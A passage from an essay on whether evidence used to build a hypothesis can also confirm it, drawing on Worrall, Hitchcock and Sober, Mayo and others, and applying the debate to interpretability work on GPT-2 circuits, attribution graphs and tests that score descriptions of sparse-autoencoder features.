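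However, the rule depends on a symmetry between the models. Suppose that the two models are equally credible and that each has 1,000 equally probable versions, one for each combination of parameter values. The first three measurements eliminate all but one version of each model, so the models remain equally credible. If model B had only ten versions, its surviving version would have started with a tenth of model B's probability, compared with a thousandth for model A's, and the same measurements would favour model B by 100 to 1. So data that fix parameters can support a general theory if its rival is more flexible. Steele and Werndl conclude that on a Bayesian account the rule holds only in special cases.

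They also describe a real case in which scientists broke this rule. Willett and colleagues wanted to explain a change in humidity near the Earth's surface between 1973 and 2003. They used two models, one with only natural influences on the climate and one that added human influences. They used the humidity data to estimate how strongly the climate responded to each influence, and found that neither response was plausibly zero. From the same data they concluded that natural influences alone could not explain the change. This seems reasonable, because the human influence could have turned out to be negligible.

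The list of heads in the GPT-2 circuit is like a set of free parameters. Under Worrall's rule, the 87% supports these 26 heads over other lists, assuming that some small group of heads produces the behaviour, but it doesn't support that assumption. The rule is probably too strict here, since the search might have found no small group that came close. But the rule is right that a researcher needs to know how easily such a search succeeds before treating its success as evidence about how the network is organised.

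By contrast, nobody adjusted the list of heads to obtain the predicted result that repeating both names would cause errors, so that result can support both the list and the general account of how the model finds the name.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give another reason for distrusting accommodation. Measurements contain errors. A scientist can almost always find a curve with enough bends to pass through every point on a graph, but it will follow the errors as well as the underlying pattern and will predict new points badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the scientist's way of fitting the data doesn't guard against this problem, called overfitting.

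One safeguard comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. He showed that under certain conditions one can estimate how well a model $M$ will predict new data from

$$\log \Pr(\text{Data}\mid L(M))-k,$$

where $L(M)$ is the version of the model that fits best and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and a height. A curve with ten parameters will fit better, but to get a higher score it has to raise the logarithm by more than 8, which means making the data about 3,000 times as probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for an explanation that is hard to vary has the same form.

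Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who have the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers after seeing all of it. If we know nothing else, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to predict new data better than Annie's, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed to predict the rest. But if the two theories are the same, or if we can calculate Akaike's score for both, it no longer matters that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't.

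In some cases accommodation carries almost no risk. In Hitchcock and Sober's example, someone measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She doesn't need to have predicted the width first for the measurement to support her conclusion.

On this account, novelty matters only as a sign that the theorist hasn't overfitted. Philosophers call this position weak predictivism, and many now hold some version of it. Patrick Maher thinks successful prediction indicates a reliable method. In his thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses that show no pattern, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person about the last toss, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1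 in $6\times10^{29}$, and this person is far more likely to have some way of knowing.

Lange changed one detail, making the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust both people about equally when they say that the next will be tails. The pattern itself gives us a reason to think that the tosses are connected, so we don't need a successful prediction to believe it. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) that his account deals with both examples better, and he denies that the order in which theory and evidence appear matters in itself. The three disagree about what novelty indicates, but none of them thinks it has value of its own.

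Fresh evidence is useful in practice because overfitting in a circuit can't be measured directly. The formula for Akaike's score requires a count of adjustable parameters, and there is no agreed way to count them for a circuit. A researcher chooses a set of heads, a cut-off for including them, a kind of ablation, a measure of success and the prompts, and may try several of each. Fresh evidence can expose an overfitted circuit without anyone having to count all these choices.

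Researchers may also misjudge their own adjustments to a theory. Chemists once believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Peter Lipton thought that scientists who fit a theory to awkward facts are liable to overlook how forced such a change is, which gives other people a reason to ask whether the evidence came before the explanation.

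### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), measured how much reusing data can distort results. The brain scans they discuss each record activity in about 100,000 small volumes called voxels. Researchers commonly select the voxels that show an interesting response and then analyse only those. If they use the same data for both steps, which the paper calls double dipping, they tend to select voxels in which random noise favours their hypothesis, and the same noise then makes the hypothesis more likely to pass the test.

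In one demonstration, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels that responded differently under any two of the conditions. They then split the data in half and used the patterns of activity in one half to identify the task and the type of object in the other. They identified both more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

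The split hadn't helped because they had already used both halves to select the voxels. When they selected voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%. On the real brain data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so double dipping had created that finding. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant, so double dipping had exaggerated a real effect.

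Reusing data can also mislead when the effect used for selection is real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under condition D. They located it by selecting voxels that were more active under A than under D, then used the same data to compare A with B. In 20 of 100 simulations they found significantly more activity under A, although a correct test at that threshold should give a false positive in about 5. The selection had found the right region, but it favoured voxels at the edges where noise had raised the reading for A.

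Five leading journals published 134 brain-scan studies of this type in 2008. Of these, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a study's main claim might not depend on the circular step, or the distortion might be small. They recommend selecting with one set of data and testing with another, or using a test whose result would be statistically independent of the selection if there were no effect.

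The error can also occur without any search for voxels. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a group of neurons shows no overall change after a treatment. The researchers notice that some neurons became more active and others less, so they divide the group by how active each neuron was before the treatment. They now find a significant result, with the quiet neurons becoming more active and the active ones less. Random fluctuation alone would produce this pattern, because a neuron that happened to be unusually quiet at first will probably be less quiet the next time.

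Interpretability researchers select heads, neurons and features in much the same way, but the comparison isn't exact. A brain gives a slightly different response each time, whereas a network in the usual experimental conditions gives the same output for the same input. The chance variation comes from the choice of inputs, and researchers can often generate thousands of those cheaply. So a fresh sample from the same 15 templates would guard against noise in the GPT-2 study without showing whether the circuit depends on something peculiar to the templates. For that, a researcher needs different kinds of sentence. (Tests of this sort on other explanations have had mixed results.)

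### Old evidence and honest data

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour objected that Bayesianism can't explain how facts people already know support theories, though they clearly do. This problem of old evidence also looks like an objection to requiring fresh evidence. If Mercury's orbit could support relativity when it was already known, it seems the Mary-and-John sentences could support the circuit.

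A defender of use-novelty can accept that Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, provided that Einstein didn't rely on it to build the theory, because the objection is to using the evidence and not to its age. Howson's reply to Glymour, to calculate as if one didn't know the fact, allows old facts to support theories. But it doesn't distinguish facts the theorist used from facts the theorist ignored, so it doesn't settle whether use-novelty matters. Anyone who wants to discount the facts the theorist used still needs an argument like Worrall's or Hitchcock and Sober's.

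Dellsén makes a more unusual objection, that accommodated evidence has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has already made a prediction has a motive to obtain data that agree with it, while one who collects the data before forming a hypothesis does not. So we should be more confident that accommodated data are accurate, and therefore, other things being equal, more confident in the hypothesis.

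The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a hypothesis $H$ has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data $D$ are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. Dellsén uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that one isn't certain of:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P(H\mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D)+P(H\mid \text{not-}D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not-}D).$$

If we are 98% sure of accommodated data but only 90% sure of predicted data, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.79 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. (The figures are invented.)

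Scientists can also mislead themselves without committing fraud. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he claimed to detect from a slight brightening of electric sparks. More than 40 other French scientists said they had seen it. N-rays don't exist, and Dellsén thinks at least some of these scientists sincerely believed they had observed what they expected to see.

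Dellsén thinks that prediction and accommodation usually both have advantages, and that it's not obvious which advantage is greater in a particular case. The advantage of accommodation disappears for people who gathered the data themselves, and he notes that faking data makes little sense when others can easily check them. His argument therefore has less force for GPT-2 small, which anyone can download and run, than for a company's private model.

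The two advantages can also go together. If someone records all the data before anyone has a hypothesis and locks half of them away, nobody can have collected that half to suit the hypothesis or used it to build the hypothesis. Dellsén's argument is a good reason to take care over who holds the data, but it doesn't show that a researcher should build and test a hypothesis on the same cases.

### Calls for falsifiable interpretability

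In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their two examples was attribution maps, some of which looked almost the same after researchers had randomised the network's parameters. Following Popper, Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove false.

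The other was single neurons that respond to a recognisable thing. Researchers had found a neuron that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, but ablating it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a training objective that penalised neurons for responding selectively to one class of image. The networks largely managed without such neurons, and sometimes performed better.

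They showed how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions is too vague to test. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but finding some wouldn't show that they matter. A better hypothesis is that ablating them will reduce accuracy, and the strongest version also predicts by how much. If the network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, ablating one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If it relies on patterns spread across many neurons, removing a pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing any one neuron.

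This is good advice, but falsifiability isn't the same as use-novelty. A researcher could observe the effects of ablation, write down a precise hypothesis that matches them, and cite the same effects in its favour. The hypothesis would be falsifiable, but it would also have been built to fit the evidence cited for it. Leavitt and Morcos came close to this problem when they warned about cherry-picked examples and the many choices researchers make while collecting and analysing data, but they didn't require separate evidence.

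Some recent papers mostly repeat or refine the 2020 request. *Position* (2026) provides a checklist for explainability papers that includes whether their claims are falsifiable, and it recommends several complementary tests over a single measure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates methods that intervene in a network higher by Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. However, intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, so it remains unclear what the feature represents.

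*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes beyond falsifiability and recommends that researchers state exactly what quantity they are estimating, how uncertain they are, and which other explanations their evidence rules out. If the evidence fits a class of circuits, they should report the class rather than a single member. The paper also recommends comparisons with shuffled or partly randomised controls, some of which take almost no effort to run.

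Other proposals concern timing. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration for AI research, which means publishing the predictions and planned experiment before running it, so that reviewers can tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. It notes that AI venues don't currently require this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies a similar idea to small language models by setting numerical pass marks before the analysis. A claim that misses its mark has failed, and the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper attributes three of its most useful results to failures that the pass marks made impossible to explain away.

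Preregistration restores the emphasis on time that philosophers had abandoned, because anyone can check the date on a public register but not what a researcher had in mind. However, a researcher can register a prediction before a test and already have a very good idea of the result. For example, they could spend months exploring the Mary-and-John templates, then register a pass mark and test the circuit on new sentences from the same templates.

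## The view that reuse is harmless when the test could have failed

A preregistered test on new sentences from the same templates would use fresh data, but a circuit that depends on a quirk of those templates would still pass it. Deborah Mayo thinks the fault that matters in a test is that a false claim could easily pass it, so using evidence to construct a claim does harm only when it makes this easier.

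### What makes a test severe

Mayo set out the idea in *Novel Evidence and Severe Tests* (1991) and has defended it since. As Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, defines it, a hypothesis $H$ passes a severe test with data $x$ if two conditions hold:

1. The data fit $H$, which means at least that they are more probable if $H$ is true than if it is false.
2. If $H$ were false, the test would very probably have produced a worse fit, or none.

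The second condition concerns the whole procedure that led to the fit, including how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. If a false hypothesis would fit this well only 3% of the time, the severity is 0.97.

Mayo used to think that researchers must state their hypotheses in advance. *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) describes the case that changed her mind. Someone had dented her 1976 Camaro, and a search near the scene turned up a car whose tail fin matched the dent. The police had its driver, Smith, reverse into the Camaro. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The same dent was used to identify Smith as the suspect and then as evidence against him, so it wasn't use-novel. But the fit would have been an extraordinary coincidence if some other car had made the dent.

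Her example of bad reuse is Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that ancient peoples had lived through cosmic catastrophes. When a culture's records didn't mention these catastrophes, he said the culture had suffered collective amnesia. He could say this about any culture with missing records, whether or not it had forgotten anything, so the missing records could never count against his claim.

Explaining away an awkward result isn't always wrong, though. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to test Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light. One set of plates seemed to contradict the prediction, and the astronomers concluded from those same plates that the Sun had distorted the telescope's mirror. Mayo thinks this was justified, because standard methods of analysis could show that the mirror had expanded unevenly. Velikovsky had no comparable way to show it if a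 culture had not suffered amnesia.

So evidence doesn't have to be use-novel to be good, and being use-novel isn't enough to make it good. The bending of starlight was a novel and surprising prediction, but Mayo says that it severely tested only one part of general relativity, because the theory could have been wrong in many other ways without changing how much light bent. The prediction that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 to make errors has a similar limit. Any mechanism that relies on detecting the repeated name should produce the same errors, so the result tests that reliance much more severely than it tests the list of 26 heads.

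### Procedures that always find a fit

Hitchcock and Sober argued that Mayo's criterion rules out good measurements. In their example of measuring a desk with a tape measure, the inferred length would have fitted the reading however long the desk was, so it seems that the test could not have failed.

Mayo replies that this confuses two probabilities. The first is the probability that the procedure will produce some hypothesis that fits, which is 1, more or less by definition, for any procedure that builds hypotheses from data. The second is the probability that it will produce a *false* hypothesis that fits, which is tiny for a tape measure. If the desk had been 200 centimetres wide, its owner would have reported about 200. 95% confidence intervals work the same way. The method always gives a range around the sample average, but the range misses the true value in only 5% of samples.

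Iseda disputes this in *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, arguing that confidence intervals are comparable in severity to the rigged reasoning that Mayo condemns. Steele and Werndl also doubt that severity separates the good cases from the bad ones as she intends. They suspect that she is partly addressing a different question from Worrall, who asks whether evidence supports one general theory over a competitor, while she asks whether a procedure is reliable.

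A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as the procedure. The researchers who found the GPT-2 circuit used path patching on one model and one task. The relevant error rate could be how often path patching misleads on that task, how often it misleads across all tasks, or how often people mislead themselves when they are free to try several methods and publish the clearest result. These rates could be very different. Mayo concedes that describing the procedure may take some work, and says she was surprised to find that in many cases there is no general way to calculate the error probability, even in purely statistical problems. She puts the burden on the researcher to show that the hypothesis has been well tested. That seems fair, but it means that researchers have to argue informally for the severity of their tests on most circuits.

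### Picking the best of 144 heads

The effect of a search on severity can sometimes be calculated. In an example from Mayo's 2008 paper, researchers compare adolescents who were breast-fed as infants with those who were not. They test 20 outcomes, such as diabetes and psychological problems, and report only the most impressive difference, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time in a single test. If breast-feeding affects none of the outcomes, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests finds a difference this impressive is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. The severity is therefore about 0.36, whereas it would have been 0.95 if the researchers had chosen that outcome beforehand.

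A search through a network can be much worse. Suppose an analyst measures how much each of 144 attention heads affects the output on 20 prompts, and averages the results for each head. No head has any effect, and the averages vary independently around zero. The analyst divides each average by its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) to get a score. The scores follow a normal curve and the pass mark is 1.645, so each head has a 5% chance of passing.

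The chance that all 144 heads fail is $0.95^{144}$, or about 0.0006. So the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{144}\approx 0.9994.$$

On average about seven heads will pass. The best of them will typically look very convincing. To see how convincing, let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that a single score falls below $z$. All 144 scores fall below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^{144}$, so the best score has an even chance of being below $z$ when

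$$\Phi(z)=0.5^{1/144}\approx 0.9952,\qquad z\approx 2.6.$$

A head chosen in advance would score 2.6 or more only about once in 200 tries. The analyst might well publish it.

Now the analyst tests the winning head on 20 fresh prompts. Its earlier luck doesn't affect the new score, which is another draw from the same normal curve, so the head passes 5% of the time, like any other head with no effect.

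Fresh prompts aren't the only remedy. The analyst could keep the original 20 and raise the pass mark, so that each head has only a $0.05/144$ chance of passing, or about 0.00035. This requires a score above 3.39. The chance that any head passes is then

$$1-\left(1-\frac{0.05}{144}\right)^{144}\approx 0.049,$$

which is about what a 5% test should give. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni adjustment. It works even if the scores aren't independent, because the chance that at least one head passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 0.05. The winning head's 2.6 now falls well short, and the reused prompts are a fair test again.

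Reuse can even be the better choice, because it can detect more real effects at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose one head does have an effect, large enough to score 3 on average over 20 prompts, and the analyst has 40 prompts. If the analyst uses 20 to choose a head and 20 to test it, the real one scores highest about 64% of the time and then passes the test about 91% of the time, so the analyst finds and confirms it in about 58% of attempts. If the analyst uses all 40 prompts for both steps, the real head's average score rises to $3\sqrt{2}$, or 4.24, and it passes the stricter threshold about 80% of the time. The risk of a false alarm when no head matters is about 5% either way.

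However, the adjustment works only if the analyst counts everything they tried. If they also tried three kinds of ablation and two measures of success, they had $144\times3\times2=864$ chances to find something, and the pass mark should be higher still. People often don't record such choices, or even notice them. The adjustment also doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect, which selection usually exaggerates even when the effect is real. And it doesn't help if all 20 prompts share a quirk.

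Adding prompts until a head passes is also a problem. Mayo discusses a researcher who keeps collecting data until a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. With normally distributed data, the interval will eventually exclude zero even if the true value is zero. The final interval looks the same as one from a sample whose size was fixed in advance, but it no longer has a 5% error rate.

### The disagreement with Bayesians

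Mayo's concern with error rates conflicts with the Bayesian argument that it doesn't matter whether a researcher picked out a head before or after seeing it pass the copying test. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, criticises tests based on Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. This comparison depends only on the data obtained, so it stays the same however many other comparisons the researcher made.

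The Bayesian calculation for that test gave a suitably cautious answer only because it assumed from the start that name movers are rare. Mayo doesn't assign prior probabilities to hypotheses, so she must account for the search in the error rate. In a new network, a researcher usually has little idea how many heads of a given kind to expect, but knows (or could have written down) how many they tried. Where both numbers are available, the two approaches should usually lead to similar caution.

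Steele and Werndl found a wider disagreement when they compared how several theories of confirmation would treat cases like the humidity study, which used its data twice. Double counting is proper on the Bayesian account and in standard hypothesis testing, and new data have no special status in either. The climate researchers followed standard testing. Their 95% interval for the human influence excluded zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if there were no such influence and the model's other assumptions held. That is a reasonable test by Mayo's standard too.

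Methods for choosing between models, by contrast, treat reuse as a possible source of error. One is cross-validation, in which a researcher leaves out one data point, fits the model to the others, measures how badly it predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. Steele and Werndl use six data points to compare a model in which $z$ depends on $x$ and $y$ with a simpler one in which it depends only on $x$. The larger model must fit all six at least as well, because it includes the simpler one as a special case. But it misses the left-out points by an average of 19.0, compared with 13.8 for the simpler model, so cross-validation selects the simpler one. The researcher tests each prediction on a point left out of the fitting, but then uses all six points to set the final parameters. Akaike's method instead reuses all the data and subtracts a penalty for doing so. With large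 samples, the two methods give about the same results.

Steele and Werndl conclude that whether double counting is legitimate depends on which theory of confirmation one adopts, and they don't choose between them. Part of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Researchers can reuse the data to find out whether humans affected humidity at all, but they have to worry about overfitting if they want to know which fitted model will predict best. For circuits, overfitting is usually the more pressing concern. Cross-validating a circuit would mean repeating the whole search each time with some prompts left out, because prompts left out only when computing the final score would still influence which heads were chosen.

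### Reusing a prompt, a measurement or a selection

"Reusing the data" can mean running the same input again, using old measurements to answer a new question, or citing the numbers that led the researcher to the hypothesis, and each carries different risks.

Running the same input again is often harmless if the researcher does something new with it. In the case of Smith's car, the dent was old, but nobody knew how well the fin would fit until he reversed into it. A researcher might likewise notice that a head attends to "Mary" in one sentence, then ablate the head on that same sentence. The researcher can't tell from the attention pattern what the ablation will do, so the hypothesis could fail.

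An analyst can also use old measurements to answer a new question. In Mayo's example of coin tosses, one counts the heads to estimate the chance of heads, but looks at the order of heads and tails to check whether the tosses are independent. Ten heads in 20 tosses are consistent with a fair coin, but getting all ten first suggests the tosses aren't independent. In the invented search, the analyst picked an attention head for its high average effect over 20 prompts. The analyst could still use the same 20 measurements to test fairly whether the effect varies unusually from prompt to prompt, because picking a sample for its high average doesn't bias its spread when the data are normally distributed.

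Reuse is a problem when a researcher cites the numbers used to choose the hypothesis, such as the winning head's score of 2.6, as evidence for it. The researcher then needs to adjust for the search or use new data.

The GPT-2 circuit's 87% falls in between. It was a new measurement, since no earlier experiment had removed everything outside the circuit at once, and it could have come out low. But Wang and colleagues had picked the heads for their effects on the same gap between the two names, so a fairly high score was likely if a small group of heads produced most of that gap. The 87% is therefore a better test of whether such a group exists than of whether these 26 heads have the roles the researchers gave them.

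### A new intervention on the same prompt

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has relied heavily on old prompts with new interventions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model out of features and traced how the features active on this prompt influenced one another and the output. The resulting diagram, which they call an attribution graph, suggested that the model got from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin".

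The graph describes the stand-in, which may work differently from the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated the graph as a source of hypotheses. To test this hypothesis, they ran the original model on the same prompt but replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features. The model then answered "Sacramento".

This was a fairly severe test. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, there is no obvious reason why changing the state should have produced "Sacramento", the capital of California. The graph that suggested the hypothesis didn't contain that answer, so the test provided new evidence even though it reused the prompt.

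The test still leaves several questions open. The graph also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies on each route. Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how the model selects the words it draws on. One successful swap also doesn't show that the model handles other questions in two steps. The strength of an intervention matters too, because a researcher who keeps increasing it until the output changes is in much the same position as one who keeps collecting data until the interval excludes zero.

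Lindsey and colleagues also selected among prompts, and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of those they tried. This selection matters a great deal to a claim about how the model usually reasons, but the swap can still confirm the explanation for Dallas, which doesn't depend on how many other prompts resisted explanation.

### When there are no other cases

Reuse is harmless if the cases cover everything the claim is about. Suppose a small network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and always gives the same output for the same input. There are only 10,000 possible pairs. A researcher runs them all, finds that the network is wrong only when both numbers are above 90, and states this as a rule. The rule comes entirely from these data, and there are no other pairs to test it on, but that also means there are none on which it could fail. Mayo makes the general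 point that if a fit would be impossible unless the hypothesis were true, the inference carries no risk of error.

This applies only to the claim about outputs. A claim about how the network adds goes further, since networks that work differently inside could give the same 10,000 answers. Analysts can also easily mistake which set of cases they have exhausted. The analyst in the invented search examined every attention head in the model, but the claim that a head matters was about prompts in general, and the analyst had seen only 20. Language models accept so many inputs that researchers can test every relevant one only for claims they have deliberately made very narrow.

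### Pass marks fixed in advance

The 2026 study *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set its pass marks before the analysis, and it shows that such marks can still fail to test anything.

Its main subject was a network of about 104,000 parameters that reads strings of brackets and outputs, at each position, the type of bracket, how deeply it is nested and whether the string is still valid. The author, an independent researcher, wrote a description of how the network does this and set four pass marks for it. The first, for behaviour, limited how far the network's output probabilities could be from those of the described algorithm (0 would be a perfect match). The others were for how well the description matched the network's weights, the effects of intervening on its parts, and the damage done by ablating them. The author then applied the marks to four more networks, trained from different random starting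 points but with the same fixed input and output weights.

| What was compared | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | below 0.0001 | 0.000174, failed | three passed, one failed |
| Weights | error below 0.001 | 0, passed | 0.26 to 0.30, all failed |
| Effects of interventions | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996, passed | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
| Damage from ablation | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997, passed | same measurement as the row above |

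The original network missed the behavioural mark by a factor of 1.74, and the study reports this as a near miss instead of relaxing the mark. The three passes provide no evidence, because none of those tests could have failed. The description was the trained network itself, tidied up and labelled, so its weights were bound to match. The two correlations were also guaranteed, because the author changed the method for predicting the effects of interventions. The author had planned to use a quick estimate based on gradients, but on five networks the correlation between these predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the mark of 0.99. The author kept that mark but replaced the estimate with a more exact one, which for mathematical reasons must equal the measured effect apart from small rounding errors.

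The study acknowledges this and warns against treating these passes as evidence that the description is right. In Mayo's terms, their severity was zero, because a wrong set of labels would have passed just as easily. Fixing the number in advance didn't help, because the method of reaching it could still change.

The account could have failed the behavioural test. To check that the test could detect a wrong account, the author made a decoy by blurring the part of the network that indicates nesting depth, and the decoy scored 977 times worse than the real network. This result shows that the test can catch a gross error, though perhaps not a subtle one. Networks with random weights can serve a similar purpose when researchers test a method.

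The failures on the other four networks were the most informative result. The networks behaved almost identically, but predictions about the parts of one didn't hold for the parts of another. This led the author to propose that the networks represent the same information in coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network did worse on another than guessing the average activity, but after a single rotation it worked nearly as well as on its own network. The failures had suggested this hypothesis, so they were weak evidence for it. The author then found the same pattern in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, where the hypothesis could have failed. The original claim about weights still failed after rotation, since even the best alignment the author could find left an error more than 250 times the pass mark.

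## Whether explanations hold on cases they were not built on

Language models accept any text, so researchers rarely run out of new cases for testing an explanation, but it is hard to choose cases that a wrong explanation would fail. Tests are most standardised for descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, because one autoencoder can contain tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand.

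### Scoring a description of a feature

The usual test has two steps. First, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of them, such as "words for bad weather". Then a second model, the judge, uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. The description scores higher the more closely these predictions match the feature's real activity. The texts used to write the description are the building cases, and the judge's texts are held-out cases as long as the two sets don't overlap.

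*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this test as one of eight measures for comparing more than 200 SAEs. It tests 1,000 features from each SAE. GPT-4o mini writes each description from the texts that activate the feature most, plus others sampled in proportion to how strongly they activate it. A judge then receives the description and 14 texts in random order. Ten of these are random, two are among those that activate the feature most, and two are "importance-weighted", meaning that texts with stronger activations are more likely to be chosen. The score is the accuracy of the judge's predictions.

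This mix of texts makes a low score unlikely. If none of the ten random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14 texts, or 71%.

The mix of test texts can also give high scores to descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature responds to all words for bad weather but most strongly to "hurricane", and the description is "mentions of hurricanes". The judge will probably be right about the two strongest texts and the ten random ones. Even if it is wrong about both importance-weighted texts, its accuracy is 12 out of 14, or 86%. But if only a tenth of the texts that activate the feature mention hurricanes, and half the test texts were a representative sample of those that activate it, the same description would score about 55%. A description that is too broad, such as "anything about nature", may also score well,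 because ten random texts might contain nothing about nature.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how much activation strength matters, without using descriptions of the features. A person or a language model gets five short texts and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate a feature. The other four activate it to a similar degree. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features from a small language model, the researchers themselves were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations.

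In a variation, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so to a different degree. When four texts were among the strongest and one was of the weakest kind, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If each feature stood for a single thing that is either present or absent, strong and weak texts should look alike, and the model should have done little better than guess. So a description based on the strongest texts may not fit the weaker ones. Paulo and Belrose also point out that a low score is hard to interpret, since the feature might be unclear or the description might be bad.

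Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use a stricter protocol. They take the texts for writing descriptions from one set of Wikipedia articles and the test texts from another. Two models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, take turns as writer and judge. The writer is given up to ten of the texts with the strongest activation and five from each quarter of the activation range. The judge is given up to 50 active texts, also spread across that range, and 50 inactive ones.

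The protocol also includes a harder comparison, in which the inactive texts activate a similar feature. A judge given the description "anything about nature" would struggle to tell these texts from ones about bad weather.

Delisle and Tan report the AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen active text higher than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5. For 100 random features in each of eight language models, the average was 0.79 with Qwen as the writer and 0.76 with Mistral. With the harder texts, it was 0.68 for both. The descriptions held on new articles, but they lost about a third of their advantage over guessing when the comparison was harder.

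In five of the eight models, descriptions were much worse for the features whose removal harms the model most. For 100 such features in GPT-2, descriptions written by Qwen had an AUROC of 0.47 against random inactive texts, slightly worse than guessing, and those written by Mistral had an AUROC of 0.67. Delisle and Tan trace the problem to a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variation in GPT-2's activity. The SAE reconstructs this direction from a somewhat arbitrary mix of features. When they removed this direction before training the SAE, the AUROC rose to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.72 for Mistral. A good average over random features can therefore hide bad descriptions of the features researchers would most like to understand.

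### Scoring well without reading the description

New texts don't help if their preparation gives away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in several widely used sets of test items. Some come from a version of the test called fuzzing, in which the judge sees a text with certain tokens (words or pieces of words) marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

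Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features, stores the results of many such tests. Chen examined 500 random features from GPT-2 small. The texts that activate them are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of these texts the strongest activation is on the middle token. The marks therefore almost always include the middle token in active texts and almost never in inactive ones.

Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The rule doesn't use the description, or even the words in the text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on active and inactive texts, was 0.979. The language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

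Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software and had to infer which version the site had used. If the site had instead used a version that scattered the marks on inactive texts at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the language models. But inactive texts also carry more marks than active ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969 whichever version the site used.

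The arithmetic behind such rules is simple. If a cue appears in a share $p$ of active texts and a share $q$ of inactive ones, answering "yes" whenever it appears gives a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p+(1-q)\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q).$$

The rule scores 0.5 when the cue is equally common in active and inactive texts. In delphi, a newer open-source package for the same test, every inactive text has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of active texts do. If the cue is the absence of that mark, the share of active texts with the cue, $p$, is 0.957 and the share of inactive texts with it, $q$, is 0, so the rule scores about 0.98.

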